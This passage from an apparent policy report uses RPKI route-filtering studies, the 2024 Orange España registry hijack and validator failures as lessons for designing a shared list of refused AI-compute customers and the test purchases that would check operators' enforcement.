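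Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TORCH*, used many more. They collected 328 blocks of IPv6 addresses that had invalid routes, mostly because of other people's mistakes, and tested an average of 216 a day between 17 and 27 December 2025. To see where other networks would send traffic for these blocks, they used old relays that unwrap a packet and forward the packet inside as if it had started at the relay. About 5,300 relays took part each day. The researchers sent packets that expired after one step, two steps and so on, and the routers where they expired usually sent replies that showed which networks the traffic passed through. If the last visible network had a known route to the wrong destination, the researchers inferred that the traffic would reach it.

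Each network's score is the share of test blocks for which its traffic did not reach the wrong destination. Of 1,685 networks, 26.9% scored above 90% and 30.4% scored below 50%. Of 17 large backbone carriers, only eight scored above 90%. Deutsche Telekom scored 99.1%, Arelion 50.0% and Level 3 40.2%.

These results look much worse than the earlier evidence that nearly all of the largest carriers reject invalid routes and that such routes hardly spread, but the studies measured different things. Tian and colleagues looked only at IPv6 and left out invalid routes that had hardly spread, the ones filtering stops best. Their relays also had to be in networks that let out packets with false sender addresses, so many of the networks in the sample were probably less careful than average. The scores are better evidence that enforcement has gaps than of how much invalid traffic gets through overall.

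### Why networks that reject invalid routes still let traffic through

Some networks make exceptions for paying customers or override the signed records by hand. Others reject an invalid route but have a default route, which sends any traffic without a more specific route to a supplier. If the supplier accepts the invalid route, the traffic still reaches the wrong network.

In one case, two networks announced the same address block, one validly and one invalidly. They probably belonged to the same organisation, so the mistake did no harm. Tian and colleagues checked 15 backbone carriers besides Tata Communications, and according to public data, 14 of them held only the valid route. But 96.5% of the traffic that the 15 carried towards the block ended up on the invalid route because it passed through Tata, which had accepted both. At least 845 other networks that depended on these carriers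 were also affected.

A cloud provider could fail in the same ways. An account manager may waive the check for a long-standing client, or staff may manually approve a doubtful customer. A provider at full capacity may pass orders to a partner that doesn't check customers. A provider may also refuse a customer, then sell the same chips to a broker who rents them to that customer. In each case, the provider could truthfully say that it has a customer check and uses it.

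Tian and colleagues also compared their results with APNIC's for 686 networks, and the two differed on 100. For 83 of those, Tian and colleagues found good filtering where APNIC had found poor filtering, and 71 of the 83 had let Cloudflare's test block through while stopping others. Some networks that passed APNIC's test accepted other invalid routes. A single, well-known test can therefore make good filtering look poor or poor filtering look good, and an AI scheme that always sent the same test customer would have the same problem. Testing AI operators also takes much more money and effort. Researchers can probe thousands of routes a day without anyone's help, whereas a test purchase requires a company, a payment method and somebody to place the order.

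### Orange España's signed records

When many operators act on shared information, one false entry can affect all of them. On 3 January 2024 an intruder logged in to Orange España's account at RIPE NCC, the European address registry. The password was "ripeadmin", and SecurityWeek's *RIPE Account Hacking Leads to Major Internet Outage at Orange Spain* reports that malware had probably stolen it. The account controlled the signed records for Orange's addresses, although Orange España had apparently never created any.

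APNIC's *Digging into the Orange España Hack* (2024) reconstructs the day from archived records. The first changes appeared at 09:28 UTC and did little damage. At about 14:20 the intruder published records naming another network as the rightful origin of several of Orange's blocks, two of which contained just over a million addresses each. More than a thousand of Orange's routes became invalid, and carriers that reject invalid routes stopped using them. Traffic to Orange fell sharply and began to recover only shortly before 18:00, after its engineers regained control of the account and published correct records.

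Those records restored service but allowed only the large blocks, so over a thousand smaller routes remained invalid. Orange corrected this on 8 January, five days after the attack. Cartwright-Cox observes in *Signed but not secure* (2024) that routes took longer to come back than to disappear.

*Routing Security Landscape* (Madory, 2025) points out that the attack worked only because other networks were rejecting invalid routes. A decade earlier, false records would have had almost no effect. A shared control therefore becomes a more attractive target as more operators enforce it, so the accounts used to manage it need stronger security as adoption grows.

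RIPE NCC (2024) identified 870 accounts whose passwords had leaked publicly, 104 of them linked to members' accounts. It had not required a second login factor, such as a code from a phone, but has since made one mandatory. It has also required longer passwords and begun to reset leaked passwords automatically. These measures would probably have stopped this intruder, but not a dishonest employee with a legitimate login.

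### Faulty software and growing load

Networks use programs called validators to check signed RPKI records for their routers. Schulmann and colleagues counted at least 53 published vulnerabilities in RPKI software, 42 of which let an attacker crash a validator. One of the worst let an attacker run their own code on the machine. Developers fixed most of these flaws quickly, but many operators didn't install the fixes. The researchers set up their own server, recorded which software contacted it, and found that 41.2% of validators had at least one severe flaw that had been public for more than a year.

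Different programs also gave different results for the same records. One validator rejected Amazon's certificates because Amazon had added an optional field to them, which left more than 6,000 of Amazon's address blocks unprotected on networks that used that program. According to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026), the engineers who write RPKI standards now publish a new one only after several programs have implemented it and work together. This should prevent some future mismatches, but it doesn't update old software.

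If a validator stops working, routers go back to accepting unchecked routes within six minutes to two hours, depending on their default settings. This behavior, called failing open, keeps traffic moving, but it also means that an attacker who can crash the validator can switch off the protection. The alternative, rejecting every route that lacks a current record, would cut off many legitimate networks. Taiwan's experience shows why operators prefer to fail open. Madory reports that an outage of several hours let all of Taiwan's signed records expire without disrupting traffic.

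Load grows with adoption too. Schulmann and Vogel (2025), in *Pruning the Tree*, counted 4,211 validators, each of which regularly contacts all 91 of the servers that publish records. A server needs enough bandwidth to send every validator a full copy:

bandwidth = number of validators × size of a full copy ÷ time in which all of them fetch it

An average copy is about 15 megabytes, and Schulmann and Vogel calculate that a server needs at least 670 megabits per second. That implies that all the validators fetch a copy within about twelve and a half minutes. If every network signed and validated, they expect copies to double in size and the number of validators to grow fivefold. A server would then need ten times the bandwidth, 6.7 gigabits per second, and RIPE NCC's much larger collection would need at least 102 gigabits per second. These figures assume that every validator downloads a full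 copy. Validators normally download only what has changed, but a server has to cope when many of them restart at once.

One careless contributor can also slow down checking for everyone. In APNIC's review, a computer took 46.5 seconds to check all the records from the end of 2024, and about 20 of those seconds were spent on one organisation's records. That organisation had nearly 16,000 entries on its list of revoked certificates and later cut them to 33. Excluding its records, checking time rose by about 25% during 2025.

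### Requirements for a shared list of refused customers

A shared list of refused AI customers would have fewer readers than the routing records, and operators using it could have a person review an entry before refusing a customer. But a mistake might be harder to undo. A route works again once networks have the correct record, whereas if a customer loses 700 chips by mistake, the operator may have rented them to someone else by the time the list is corrected.

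Only an operator or official body that holds the evidence should be able to add an entry. The author should sign each entry, and a second employee should approve it with a physical security key. Entries that affect many customers need further limits, since two records were enough to invalidate most of the affected Orange routes. A warning about a network of distillers may match thousands of accounts at once. It could apply immediately to accounts opened in the last month, which would include most replacements for banned accounts, and to older accounts only after review.

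The scheme should also alert the author and the operators that serve the customer whenever an entry changes. The first unexplained changes to Orange's records came almost five hours before the outage, enough time to lock the account if somebody had been watching.

If the list is unreachable, operators should keep using their last copy. Existing customers should stay connected unless that copy names them, because an outage isn't evidence against them. But an operator can hold a new customer's order for hundreds of chips until the list is reachable again, and a model seller can open new accounts with low limits. If they accepted every new customer during an outage, a barred customer could get in by attacking the list's server first. After 24 hours, staff should check the waiting orders themselves and decide on them, so that a long outage doesn't stop all new business.

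Corrections need to reach operators at least as fast as refusals do. The neutral body that runs the list should keep sending each correction until every operator that received the original entry confirms that it has restored the customer's access. Two hours is a reasonable limit for restoring access to hosted models, and one day for rented chips. Operators should also preserve a suspended customer's data, and if possible its place in the queue for chips, until the appeal period ends.

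An operator that knows an entry is wrong shouldn't have to wait for the official correction. RPKI software lets a network ignore a particular record through a local exceptions file. Cartwright-Cox recommends this for emergencies like Orange's, since an official update may take up to half an hour to spread. An AI scheme should allow the same kind of exception, but record who made it and cancel it after a few days. Otherwise, temporary exceptions will become a permanent way around the control.

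At least two independent programs should be able to read the list and reach the same decisions on a common set of test entries. The list's server can record which version each operator runs, as Schulmann and colleagues did, and the scheme can suspend members that ignore repeated warnings to update. The load on the server should be manageable. If 5,000 operators and resellers each downloaded a 10-megabyte list every five minutes, the server would need about 1.3 gigabits per second. Downloading only 10 kilobytes of changes each time would reduce that to about 1.3 megabits per second, plus spare capacity for members that need a full copy.

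### An acceptance test

The most convincing test of a customer check is to try to buy something the operator should refuse. Testers would pair each forbidden order with a lawful one for the same product and quantity, much as Cloudflare compares a valid and an invalid address. An operator that accepts the lawful order and refuses the forbidden one is applying the rule. If it refuses both, it may just be turning away unfamiliar customers.

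If *n* forbidden orders all fail to get through, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

| Forbidden orders, all refused | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A control that refuses all 60 test orders could still fail about one time in twenty. If one order gets through, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 7.7%, and testers would need 93 orders with only one failure to keep that limit at 5%. They should fix the number of orders in advance, because if they keep testing until they get a set of 60 with no failures, they will eventually get one.

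The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose 20 of 200 resellers never check anyone. If testers place three orders with each of 20 randomly chosen resellers, they have an 11% chance of missing all the careless ones. If they instead place one order with each of 60 resellers, the chance is about 1 in 2,000. Even then, the result describes resellers only as a group, because one refusal is very little evidence about the reseller that made it.

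Three groups each need a separate set of 60 test orders: large cloud providers and model developers, neoclouds, and resellers. Otherwise, good results from one group could hide bad ones from another. The orders should vary in name, country, payment method and size. Some should split a large order among several operators, and some should come from a refused customer using a new name.

Operators would agree to such tests when they join but wouldn't know when the tests would happen. Testers would cancel each order before anyone used the chips or the model. The government that made the rule should also agree to the tests, since a completed sale could itself break export law. Testers can easily check whether operators refuse a fictional company on the shared list. Checking whether operators discover a hidden Chinese parent is harder, because testers shouldn't forge company records, and a real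 Chinese company that helped them might be punished in China.

Test purchases don't measure everything, so the scheme should have to pass all of the following:

| Measure | Passing result |
|---|---|
| Forbidden orders | None accepted in 60 for each group |
| Time from ban to refusal at every tested operator | 2 hours for hosted models, 24 hours for rented chips |
| Time from correction to restored service | The same limits |
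| Wrongful refusals | Below 1 in 1,000, with at least 3,000 lawful customers reviewed |
| Share of capacity tested | At least 90% |

To measure how quickly a ban takes effect, testers add a fictional company to the list and try to buy from each operator at intervals. The result that matters is the slowest operator's time. If 19 operators act within ten minutes and the twentieth takes three days, the average is under four hours, but the customer has had three days of access. The lawful test orders can't replace the review of real customers, because even if none of 60 orders were refused, the wrongful refusal rate could plausibly be 5%, which is fifty times the limit.

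The share of capacity tested limits how much enforcement the tests can show. If testers choose chip providers in proportion to their capacity, cover 90% of the total and can't rule out a 5% failure rate, they have evidence of enforcement on about 86% of capacity (0.90 × 0.95). A pass would show that the tested operators refuse barred customers, but those customers might still find enough chips in the untested 10%. Testers should repeat the tests at least once a year and whenever the rule or the software changes substantially.

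### Signs that a scheme exists only on paper

If a scheme publishes how many members it has, but not how many customers they refused or how they did in tests, outsiders have no reason to think anything has changed. The scheme's own records can show more. A member that hasn't downloaded the list for a month can't be applying it, and one that has spent a year in the observation stage has probably decided to stay at that stage.

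A scheme that has never corrected an entry is also suspicious. Its members may not be refusing anyone, or customers may have no way to appeal. If members screen 100,000 lawful customers and wrongly refuse 0.1% of them, about 100 customers will have grounds to complain. Other bad signs are a growing number of manual exceptions, full attestations for nearly every reseller's clients (telephone carriers have given their top level of attestation to many calls they hadn't checked), and members that fail tests without consequence.

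A low number of refusals is harder to interpret, because barred customers may have stopped applying. Madory describes a similar case from 2024, when Brazil ordered internet providers to block the social network X. Some did so by announcing X's addresses as their own, and the false routes leaked abroad. Only the routes to addresses without signed records appeared in public data, probably because other networks had rejected the rest, and users outside Brazil noticed nothing. An AI scheme that worked as well might also have few refusals to report, but its members would still refuse the testers' forbidden orders.
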